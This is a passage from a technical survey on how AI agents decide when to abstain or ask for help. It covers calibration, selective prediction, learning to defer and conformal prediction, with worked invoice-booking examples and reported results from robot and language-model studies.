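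This reward has the right optimum, but reinforcement learning can fail to teach the model how heavily errors are penalized. The training method samples eight responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the other seven. If all eight are answers and three are right, a right answer earns 1 − t and the others average 2/7 − t, so its advantage is 5/7. A wrong answer's advantage is −3/7. The threshold t cancels out of both advantages, so the model gets the same update whether the penalty for errors is small or large. It can learn the penalty only from groups in which some responses abstain, and an overconfident model may seldom abstain.

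Terven and colleagues compared four versions of this training with a different approach, in which the original model answers every question and a separately trained selector decides whether to release the answer. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The results below average thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among answers | Average score | Average score on NQ-Open |
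|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's "True" probability, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the original model, mostly by making it answer less often. But on TriviaQA it did no better than calibrating the probability the model already gave to "True", and the differences between its four versions varied between training runs. The selector answered more questions and made fewer errors because it separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.85, versus 0.78 for the "True" probability). Refitting the original probability with the same 8,000 labels gave no such gain.

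The researchers then tested every method on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without refitting the calibration. All of them scored worse than a model that always says "I don't know". This was partly due to grading, because the program accepted only listed answers. A human reviewer, helped by ChatGPT, checked 150 responses from both sets and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, still no better than abstaining every time.

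## When asking for help is worth its cost

Terven and colleagues gave "I don't know" a fixed score of zero. An agent that asks for help, by contrast, usually gets an answer, but the question takes someone's time and the answer may be wrong. The agent therefore has to weigh its confidence against the harm a mistake would cause, the time a question would take and the helper's accuracy.

### The basic rule

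Suppose a wrong booking costs L and a question to the bookkeeper costs c. She now makes mistakes too, and is right with probability q. If the agent's pick is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p)L on average, and asking costs c + (1 − q)L. Asking is cheaper when

p < q − c/L.

If a wrong booking costs $100, a question costs $5 and the bookkeeper is right 95% of the time, the cut-off is 0.95 − 5/100 = 0.90. At that confidence, acting and asking each cost $10 on average. The cut-off rises to 0.945 if a mistake costs $1,000 and falls to 0.70 if it costs $20. It never exceeds the helper's accuracy, q, because an agent that is right 96% of the time gains nothing from asking a helper who is right 95% of the time, even if questions are free.

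For a helper who is always right, the cut-off is 1 − c/L. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that may reject a case. A single cut-off is enough when each case stands alone, but *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves that the best cut-off can change during a long task.

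### What a miscalibrated agent loses

Suppose the agent states 95% confidence on invoices that it gets right only 70% of the time. It books them alone, which costs $30 on average, when asking would cost $10. If it states 80% on invoices that it gets right 97% of the time, it asks and pays $10, when booking them alone would cost $3 on average. If it states 30% on invoices that it gets right 60% of the time, it loses nothing, because it should ask either way.

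A wrong decision costs L times the distance between the true frequency and the cut-off. In this example, overconfidence can therefore cost up to $90 per invoice, and underconfidence up to $10. A wrong decision happens only when the cut-off lies between the stated confidence and the true frequency, so it costs at most L times the gap between those two. The average loss is therefore at most L times the ECE, if the ECE is computed with a separate bin for each confidence level. An ECE of 0.13 costs at most $13 per invoice, but the agent with that ECE in the ten-invoice example loses nothing, because each of its three confidence levels is on the correct side of 0.90. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers would do much worse. It stated nearly 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time, so it would never ask, and its errors would cost an average of $37 per case.

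Gopalan and Hu's theorem implies that if the agent is perfectly calibrated, no rule based on confidence alone does better than this cut-off, because the cut-off picks the action with the lower expected loss at every confidence level.

Conversely, any miscalibration hurts someone who trusts the forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has *swap regret*, which is how much a person could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) credits this result to Foster and Vohra. For example, an agent that states 95% when the truth is 93% loses nothing at a cut-off of 0.90. But if a mistake costs $500, the cut-off is 0.94, and the agent loses $5 on each of those invoices.

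This loss is hard to measure from a sample. If no confidence level repeats, a swap chosen in hindsight can fit every outcome, so a perfectly calibrated agent appears to have lost a lot. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure of calibration error can both cap the loss from acting on exact forecasts and shrink to zero on large samples from a calibrated forecaster. They get around this by changing how people use the forecasts. If the agent rounds its confidence before applying the cut-off, many cases share each level, and a developer can estimate the loss.

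An agent can also make better decisions about when to ask by using more than its stated confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of data. For example, suppose an agent states 80% confidence on every invoice but is right on 95% of the domestic ones and 40% of the foreign ones. With a single cut-off of 0.90, it asks about all of them. With a low enough cut-off for domestic invoices, it books those without asking, at an expected cost of $5 each instead of the $10 it costs to ask.

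### Capping the error rate instead

Sometimes nobody can quantify the harm from a mistake or the burden of a question. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. In *selective prediction*, the developer instead sets the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the agent answers, and the agent answers as many as it can within that limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, in which the developer fixes the share of cases to answer and minimises the errors among them.

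The two agents from the ten-invoice example have very different trade-offs:

| Invoices booked alone | Wrong, first agent | Wrong on average, agent that always gives 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 30% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |

Only the order of the confidence levels matters here, so temperature scaling would not change any of these figures. Selective prediction depends on discrimination, so it works with any score that ranks cases well, even a badly calibrated one.

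To guarantee an error rate, the developer needs a bound that holds for future cases. Suppose the agent would answer m of the held-out examples at some cut-off and gets k of those wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the number b that solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k mistakes or fewer would be exactly δ. The true rate therefore exceeds b with probability less than δ. This is the tightest possible bound for a single cut-off.

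Their algorithm finds the cut-off by binary search. It starts at the median confidence, lowers the cut-off if the bound on the error rate is below the target, and raises it otherwise. It repeats this about log₂(n) times, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 checked invoices, it tests ten cut-offs, and each gets a tenth of the allowed δ. If δ is 5% overall and the agent makes no mistakes on the 500 invoices above the median, the bound is 1.05%, compared with 7.3% from Hoeffding's inequality.

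The proof assumes each cut-off is fixed in advance, but the search uses earlier results to pick later ones. A cautious developer can divide δ among all 1,000 possible cut-offs instead, which raises the bound in this example to about 2%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that was right on 93.5% of the pictures. They used about 5,000 pictures to choose the cut-off and another 5,000 to check it, with δ = 0.1%:

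| Target error rate | Pictures answered | Error rate on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also covers only the cases that the agent answers. An error rate of 1% on 79% of the pictures says nothing about whether a helper would do any better on the other 21%. (The same is true of a rule that asks whenever a prediction set leaves more than one option.)

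### When the helper would fail too

The basic rule assumes that the bookkeeper is equally accurate on every invoice. In reality her accuracy varies, and some invoices are hard for everyone. Suppose the company receives 200 invoices of four kinds, and the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated on each kind:

| Kind | Invoices | Agent right | Bookkeeper right | Mistakes prevented by asking about all | Gain per question |
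|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible scan | 25 | 20% | 24% | 1 | −$1 |
| Foreign | 25 | 50% | 98% | 12 | $43 |
| New domestic supplier | 50 | 85% | 97% | 6 | $7 |
| Familiar supplier | 100 | 98% | 99% | 1 | −$4 |

If the bookkeeper has time for 25 questions and the agent starts with its least certain cases, it will ask only about illegible scans. That prevents one mistake on average, while asking about the foreign invoices would prevent twelve. No single confidence cut-off works well, because any cut-off high enough to include the new suppliers also includes the scans.

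The better rule compares the two accuracies on each case x and asks when

q(x) − p(x) > c/L.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal when one model can pass cases to a second, and that confidence alone works just as well if it ranks cases in the same order as the gain from asking. That condition holds, for example, when the helper is equally accurate on all cases, but it does not hold in the table.

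In one experiment, the first model recognised all 1,000 classes in the ImageNet picture collection, and the second specialised in its 119 classes of dog. The rule based on the first model's confidence kept sending pictures of other things to the specialist. When the rule also took the specialist's confidence into account, the first model passed on mainly pictures of dogs. This extra information made little difference when the second model had trained on all the pictures. In another experiment, the training pictures for some classes had random labels, so both models did no better than chance on those classes. The confidence rule wasted requests on them, much as the invoice agent does on illegible scans.

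An agent usually can't look at the helper's confidence before deciding whether to ask. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the gain from asking. They label each held-out case +1 if only the helper was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average label among similar cases is q − p, the quantity the rule uses. But this method requires the helper's answers on all the held-out cases, and it gains nothing if the helper's errors follow no pattern that the first model can detect. The small network can also overfit, as it did when the helper was a dog specialist trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures.

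### Training the agent and the deferral rule together

The methods so far treat the agent's own skills as fixed. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model and its deferral rule together to work well with a particular helper. In one of the paper's examples, a model that detects skin cancer is unreliable on a form without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on that form, the model should give its own answer even when it is uncertain. The paper also shows that older methods with a fixed penalty for abstaining are the special case of learning to defer in which the helper performs equally well on every input.

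Joint training helps most when the model can't be good at everything. Suppose the invoice agent is a simple model that can learn the rules for either domestic or foreign invoices, but not both. If domestic invoices are more common, a model trained alone would mostly learn the domestic rules. But if the bookkeeper is perfect on domestic invoices and poor on foreign ones, the model should learn the foreign rules and pass her the domestic ones. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) tested a setting like this in 200 simulations with simple linear models. Joint training beat separately trained estimates of the model's and the helper's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when training ignored the right answer on cases that the helper got right.

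The natural training target is the number of mistakes the team makes, but this number is hard to minimise directly. A tiny change to the model usually changes no decisions at all, so it gives the training process no direction. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as one more option beside the possible answers. The model gives each option a share s, with the shares adding up to 1, and its loss on a training case is

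−ln s(right answer) − h × ln s(defer),

where h is 1 if the helper was right on that case and 0 if not. To see why this works, suppose the possible accounts for an invoice have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the helper is right with probability q. The average loss is lowest when the model divides each of these four numbers by 1 + q:

| | Account A | Account B | Account C | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
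| Helper right 80% of the time | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Helper right 50% of the time | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The model takes the option with the largest share, so it defers in the first row and picks account A in the second. Both decisions are right if asking has no downside, since the helper's accuracy exceeds 60% only in the first row. The shares themselves aren't calibrated confidence, but dividing account A's share by the total for all accounts recovers the 60%.

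A loss with this property is *consistent*, meaning that any predictor that minimises it also makes the best possible decisions. Theorists usually treat consistency as a minimum requirement. It guarantees the right result for a model that can represent any function and is trained to the exact optimum on unlimited data. It gives no error rate for a real model trained on 2,000 examples, and Mozannar and Sontag warn that it may not guarantee much if the ideal predictor is outside the class of models being trained. Their finite-sample bound applies to a model that directly minimises the number of mistakes, a problem the surrogate loss was meant to avoid.

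A surrogate loss can fail even when a perfect solution exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the earlier consistent losses lack realizable consistency. A loss has this property if minimising it finds a model and deferral rule that make almost no mistakes whenever some pair in the chosen class makes none. A multiclass version of the loss that Madras and colleagues used has this property but lacks ordinary consistency. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a model trained with it learned never to defer, because the model's loss on its training pictures fell to nearly zero while the helper's stayed the same.

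The consistent loss did well in the same experiments. With only 2,000 training pictures and a simulated helper who knew five of the ten classes, the team was right 70.1% of the time using the consistent loss and 62.3% using separate estimates of the two accuracies. In a test with labels from real people, who were right on 95.2% of the pictures, the team was right on 96.3% using the consistent loss and 95.1% using separate estimates.

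The more accurate team also asked for help on 48% of those pictures, compared with 21% for the other team. If a mistake costs $100 and a question costs $5, the joint method costs $6.13 per picture and the separate estimates cost $5.94. This isn't quite a fair test, because neither method took the price of questions into account. But it shows that a team's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its questions were worth asking.

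### The value of support

In learning to defer, the helper takes over the case. An agent more often uses help to revise its own work, for example when it looks something up or asks its user a question. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, analyse this situation. The agent sees a case x and drafts an answer y₀. If it asks, it then produces a second answer y₁. A variable g is 1 if help materially improved the result and 0 if not. Where answers are right or wrong, g is 1 only if y₀ was wrong and y₁ is right. The *value of support* is the probability of this, given what the agent knows when it decides:

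val(x, y₀) = P(g = 1 | x, y₀).

The *missed-support error* is the share of cases with g = 1, where asking would have helped, in which the agent acted alone. The developer sets a limit ε on this error, and the agent should ask as rarely as possible while staying within that limit.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy asks whenever the value of support is above some threshold. The argument resembles packing a bag with the most valuable items for their weight. Every request costs the same, and a request with value 0.48 catches 0.48 useful cases on average, so the agent should start with the highest values. In the table of 200 invoices, help is useful in 20 cases on average (if it never turns a right answer into a wrong one):

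| Limit on missed requests | What the agent asks about | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Foreign invoices and a random half of the new suppliers | 50 |
| 10% | Foreign invoices and all new suppliers | 75 |
| 5% | These and the illegible scans | 100 |
| 0% | Everything | 200 |

Lowering the limit from 10% to 5% takes 25 more questions, which cost $125 and prevent one $100 mistake. A developer who knows the costs can avoid this by setting the threshold at c/L = 0.05, which gives the 10% policy. When the costs are unknown, a limit is easier to state than a threshold, but meeting it may cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

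The definition of g also leaves out the harm that help can do. In the paper's experiments, a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, correctly diagnosed 37.4% of medical cases without help and 36.9% with it. Help corrected 10.6% of its answers, so it must also have changed about 11.1% from right to wrong. Always asking for help would eliminate this model's missed requests but slightly lower its accuracy.

### Learning only from rounds in which the agent asked

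In practice the agent doesn't know the value of support and has to learn it on the job. It finds out whether help was useful only when it asks, so Kiyani and colleagues have it sometimes ask at random. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent drafts an answer and computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the value of support.
2. If the score is at or above the current threshold λ, it asks. If the score is lower, it still asks with a small fixed probability μ, such as 0.1.
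3. If it asked, it observes g. If it did not, it learns nothing and changes nothing.
4. If help was useful, it changes the threshold to λ − (η/p) × [(1 − p) × b − α]. Here p is the probability with which it asked (1 or μ), b is 1 if the score was below λ and 0 otherwise, α is the target for the missed-support error, and η sets the size of the steps.

With α = 0.2, μ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a useful request above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.002, so the agent will ask a little less. A useful request below the threshold lowers it by 0.07. This step is much larger because it is divided by p. The agent asks for help in only one in ten low-scoring cases, so each useful request among them counts as ten, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. The steps balance when 22% of the useful cases score below the threshold. The agent misses nine tenths of those, which is the intended 20%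 of all useful cases.

The agent can use the same observations to make its score more accurate. After each request, it adjusts the score to reduce the squared difference from g, again weighted by 1/p. This squared difference is the Brier score, applied to whether help would improve the result instead of whether the agent is right.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of cases. If help would be useful in N of the rounds so far, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

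missed-support error ≤ α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN).

The first added term comes from the time the threshold takes to adjust, and the other two from learning only through random requests. For α = 0.2, μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows:

| Rounds in which help is useful | Bound on the missed-support error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
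| 100,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

If help is useful for one invoice in ten, the theorem guarantees that the agent misses at most 40% of useful requests only after 100,000 invoices. The actual error may approach the target much sooner. A larger μ tightens the bound but makes the agent ask for help with more cases that it predicts it will handle well.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the cases arise or how good the score is. It requires that α be smaller than 1 − μ, and that whether help would be useful in a round not depend on that round's random draw. Foster and Vohra's forecaster needed similar protection from the rainmaker. The strongest requirement is that the agent can observe g whenever it asks, so someone has to judge whether the second answer was better. Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting any change in the answer as an improvement if the helper is reliable.

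The bound limits missed requests over the whole run, so the misses could all fall on foreign invoices or in a single week. It doesn't limit needless requests. If the score carries no information, the agent must ask for help in 80% of cases to keep the missed-support error at 20%.

### Results on four tasks

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on three models and four tasks. In medical diagnosis, the agent started with a patient's first symptoms and could ask for more history, examination findings and lab results. In table queries, help let the agent run database commands instead of relying on its own reading of the table. In household planning, a resident told a simulated robot where objects were and what to avoid. In competition mathematics, a stronger model answered questions about particular steps without giving the full solution.

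For comparison, each model first decided for itself when to ask. The first figure in each cell below is the share of useful requests that it missed. The second is the share it would have missed on average by asking equally often at random, which is simply 100% minus its rate of asking:

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 71% / 77% | 53% / 53% | 28% / 46% |
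| Table queries | 11% / 24% | 43% / 54% | 63% / 70% |
| Household planning | 58% / 58% | 34% / 37% | 46% / 51% |
| Mathematics | 71% / 72% | 14% / 35% | 37% / 47% |

In several cells, the model's own judgment about when to ask was no better than chance. Gemini's judgment was much better than chance on mathematics, but it asked for help on about 65% of the problems, while help would have corrected only 4% of its answers, so about 94% of its requests were needless. This was partly because the model was told in its prompt that asking was worthwhile if it had any doubt. A different prompt might have changed how often the models asked, though not necessarily how well they chose when to ask.

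The researchers then set the algorithm's target to the share of useful requests each model had missed, and compared how often the algorithm and the model deciding alone asked for help. The missed-support error converged to the target in all twelve combinations of model and task. The agent asked less often than the model alone in all twelve when it learned its score from a numerical summary of the input text, and in eleven when it learned a correction to the model's own estimate of whether help would improve its answer. Without a correction, that estimate was unreliable, and on some tasks it led to far more requests than the model's own decisions.

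These gains came with ideal feedback, because the researchers computed g from answer keys or reference plans. The three models are also much weaker than the best current ones, which may be better judges of when they need help. On diagnosis with Gemini, a score based only on the patient's description did as well as one that also used the draft answer, so the agent could decide whether to ask before drafting an answer. The choice of g greatly affected how good a model's own decisions looked. On household planning, Gemini missed 34% of useful requests if any improvement to the plan counted as useful, and 51% if the plan made with help had to reach a fixed standard.

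## Asking when a prediction set leaves more than one option

An agent can also use elimination to decide when to ask for help. It lists the possible answers, rules out the implausible ones, and acts if exactly one is left. Otherwise it asks. *Conformal prediction* sets how implausible an answer must be before the agent rules it out. It guarantees that the right answer is among the remaining answers with a chosen probability, even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated.

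### Split conformal prediction

The most common version needs n held-out cases with known answers, and a miss rate ε that the developer is willing to accept:

1. Give each held-out case a *nonconformity score*, which is high if the right answer looked implausible to the agent. A common choice is 1 minus the agent's confidence in the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
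3. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With n = 400 and ε = 0.15, the product is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the cut-off is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.78. The invoice agent then keeps every account to which it gives at least 22% confidence:

| Invoice | Highest confidences | Accounts kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar supplier | 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 | 1 | Books it |
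| Two suppliers with similar names | 0.51, 0.44, 0.03 | 2 | Asks which of the two |
| Illegible scan | 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 | 0 | Asks |

The proof starts by adding the score of the new invoice's right account to the 400 held-out scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401. If its rank is at most 341, it is no higher than the 341st held-out score, so the agent keeps the right account. The probability of this is 341/401, or just over 85%. Ties can only raise this probability.

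This 85% is an average over both new invoices and possible sets of held-out examples. For one set of 400, the true coverage usually lies between about 81% and 89%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to calculate a safer cut-off from the binomial distribution. Using the 357th score instead of the 341st makes it at least 99% certain that the coverage is 85% or more.

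### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this rule for robots whose plans come from a language model. Their system, KnowNo, turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. The model reads a description of the scene and the user's instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and takes the model's probabilities for the five letters as its confidence. (The probability of a whole written action would be a poor score, because longer sentences get lower probabilities.)

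In one example, a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The model assigns 44% confidence to the plastic bowl, 41% to the metal bowl and less than 10% to each of the other actions. Two actions remain after applying the 21% confidence cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the user means.

The person is supposed to choose the right action if it is in the set and stop the robot if it isn't. The plan then fails only if the right action is missing from the set, so coverage of 85% ensures that at least 85% of plans succeed. This guarantee assumes that the person never chooses wrongly. If the robot asks in 90% of tasks and the person errs in 5% of those, the success rate can fall by another 4.5 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction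 set isn't fully defined, since the set doesn't specify how to combine its options with what the person already knows.

### Plans with several steps

Coverage of 85% at each step isn't enough for a longer task. If misses were independent, a five-step plan would succeed only 44% of the time. The steps also aren't independent or exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one held-out example. Its score is 1 minus the model's lowest confidence in a right action at any step. With 400 tasks, the cut-off is again the 341st lowest score, and the robot uses it at every step. The right action is in the set at every step exactly when the task's score is no higher than the cut-off, which happens in at least 85% of new tasks.

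The held-out sequences show what the robot sees after it has done everything right so far. As long as every prediction set contains the right action, the robot either takes that action without help or gets it from the person, so it stays in situations like the held-out ones. A mistake would take it into situations the sequences don't cover, but by then the plan already counts as a failure in the proof.

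If several actions are acceptable, such as fetching either of two sodas, the calibration uses the acceptable one with the highest confidence. The person must also choose the acceptable action that the model ranks highest, so the robot lists the options in order of confidence.

### How often KnowNo asked

The researchers used 400 calibration scenarios and aimed for 99% certainty about the coverage. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". Among the methods they compared, KnowNo had the success rate closest overall to the 85% target. On instructions with unclear positions, it needed up to 24% less help than a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their confidences sum to a chosen level.

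They then tested real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which the robot knew only in part. The other fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. They tuned the simpler method to produce right plans about as often as KnowNo:

| Task and method | Target | Plan right | Task completed | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
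| Sorting, adding up confidence | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, adding up confidence | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0 |

The plans met the target in both settings, but only with a lot of help. The sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers only the plan, not its execution.

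KnowNo also worked with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. The model favoured options D and E regardless of their content, yet 87% of its plans in the kitchen were still right. Because its confidence scores were poor, KnowNo asked for help on 86% of tasks, up from 67% with the stronger model.

### Fewer questions and other kinds of help

An overconfident model can make an agent ask for help constantly. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tested Gemma3-1B, a very small language model, on finding and moving objects in a grid. Before training, it often gave a wrong action high confidence. The right actions therefore had such high nonconformity scores that the cut-off excluded none of the six possible actions from any set, and the agent asked for help at every step.

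Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training that applies when the right action is in the set and a rival is too. During training, they repeatedly recalculated the cut-off, since it changes with the model. These are the results for new missions, with a target of 95%:

| Training | Steps with a request | Missions right, with help | Missions without any request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
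| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| With the penalty | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

Most of the reduction came from making the model better at the task. The penalty helped more when the target was lower. At 85%, it cut requests from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the requirement that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has a language model describe the results. The options are these descriptions and "none of the above". The robot acts if one description remains and asks a question if several options remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm and later learns from the correction.

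They compared this with a person who watched and stepped in at will, and with a robot that asked for guidance when several copies of its controller disagreed. The figures are the average share of steps on which a person intervened, with each question counted as one step:

| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | Person decides | Controllers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
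| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut and peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what the movements would do, so a simulator error can still produce a confident wrong action.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applied whole-task calibration to robots that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. It also tested the shortcut of treating each step as a separate held-out example. For one navigation model, with a target of 90%, the shortcut's sets contained the right move on only 85.4% of steps. Calibrating on whole routes raised this to 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

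Sets that large would trigger constant requests, so Feliren and colleagues let the robot act on its top choice unless the set exceeded a certain size. A simulated helper who was always right supplied the move when the robot asked:

| Robot asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
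| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

These measured success rates carry no guarantee. Help changes what the robot sees next, and a robot that acts while several moves remain in its prediction set may choose a wrong one even though the set contains the right one.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies the same approach to conversation. Its chatbot keeps asking for clarification until a language model's rating of the ambiguity of the user's question passes a cut-off. The cut-off is calibrated so that the chatbot has a chosen probability of asking enough questions before it answers. A higher probability requires more questions.

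### What the guarantee leaves open

Coverage doesn't limit how often an agent asks for help, since an agent that keeps every option has perfect coverage and always asks. Ren and colleagues prove that KnowNo's sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's confidence equals the true probabilities. But the smallest average size doesn't always lead to the fewest questions. Sets of 1, 1, 1 and 5 options have an average size of 2 and lead to one question, while four sets of 2 have the same average and lead to four.

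The guarantee also doesn't cap the error rate among cases the agent handles alone. Suppose the agent acts alone on 20% of invoices and asks about the rest. With 85% coverage, all the misses could fall among the invoices it books alone, and three quarters of those bookings would be wrong.

As with calibration, a good average can hide failures within groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25.

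*From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses prediction sets when several language models debate a question over several rounds. Its guarantee holds for any round the developer chooses in advance. A system that stops as soon as one option remains needs a stronger guarantee, because the round it stops at depends on the sets.

### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

Ideally, the right account would be in the set with 85% probability for each individual invoice. Vovk proved that no distribution-free method can achieve this usefully when exact inputs essentially never repeat. (He credits an earlier version of the result to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.)

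Suppose there are 40 supplier accounts. For any invoice and any account, say number 17, we can imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that account 17 is right for this invoice and a tiny range of nearly identical ones. A sample of 400 invoices would almost certainly contain none of these, so the agent cannot distinguish the two worlds. In the second world, its set for this invoice must include account 17 at least 85% of the time, so it must do so in the real world too. The same argument applies to the other 39 accounts. The set must therefore contain at least 0.85 × 40 = 34 accounts on average, and the agent would nearly always ask.

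One might settle for coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. An easy way to get this is to make sets that miss the right answer in at most 1.5% of all cases, since they can then miss it in at most 15% of the cases in any such group. With 400 examples, this means using the 395th score, which makes the sets much larger. Barber and colleagues prove, for numerical predictions such as a change in blood pressure, that essentially no distribution-free method does better than this crude solution. Coverage is hard to achieve here because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of, such as an arbitrary collection of unrelated patients.

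### Coverage within chosen groups

A developer can still guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance. If the groups don't overlap, Vovk's method calculates a separate cut-off for each. For example, if 300 of the held-out invoices are domestic and 100 are foreign, the cut-offs are the 256th domestic score and the 86th foreign score. If the agent is less accurate on foreign invoices, it will usually keep more accounts for them and ask about them more often. The proof is the same as before, applied to each group.

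For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for every sufficiently common group and give each case the most cautious cut-off among its groups. A large foreign invoice would get either the cut-off for large invoices or the one for foreign invoices, whichever keeps more accounts. This method always gives the required coverage, but its sets are useful only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. For example, a collection might contain every group of cases within some distance of a given case. If 801 or more numbers describe each case, that collection is too rich for 400 examples, and no method can do better than the crude solution.

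*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a more flexible compromise. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), which applies it to language models, explains that coverage for every input is equivalent to

E[ f(X) × (covered − (1 − ε)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if not. Requiring this only for f = 1 gives ordinary average coverage. If f can also be 1 for foreign invoices and 0 for the rest, the condition adds coverage among foreign invoices. Functions that rise gradually, for example with the length of a question, rule out errors that become steadily more common as questions get longer. The developer has to choose a limited family of functions, so some kinds of case always remain unprotected.

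### When the cases keep changing

All these results assume exchangeability, which an agent's surroundings can break. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models that answered alone, then showed them other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average was still 76%.

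If the agent learns the right answer after each case, it can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the allowed miss rate itself:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − miss_t).

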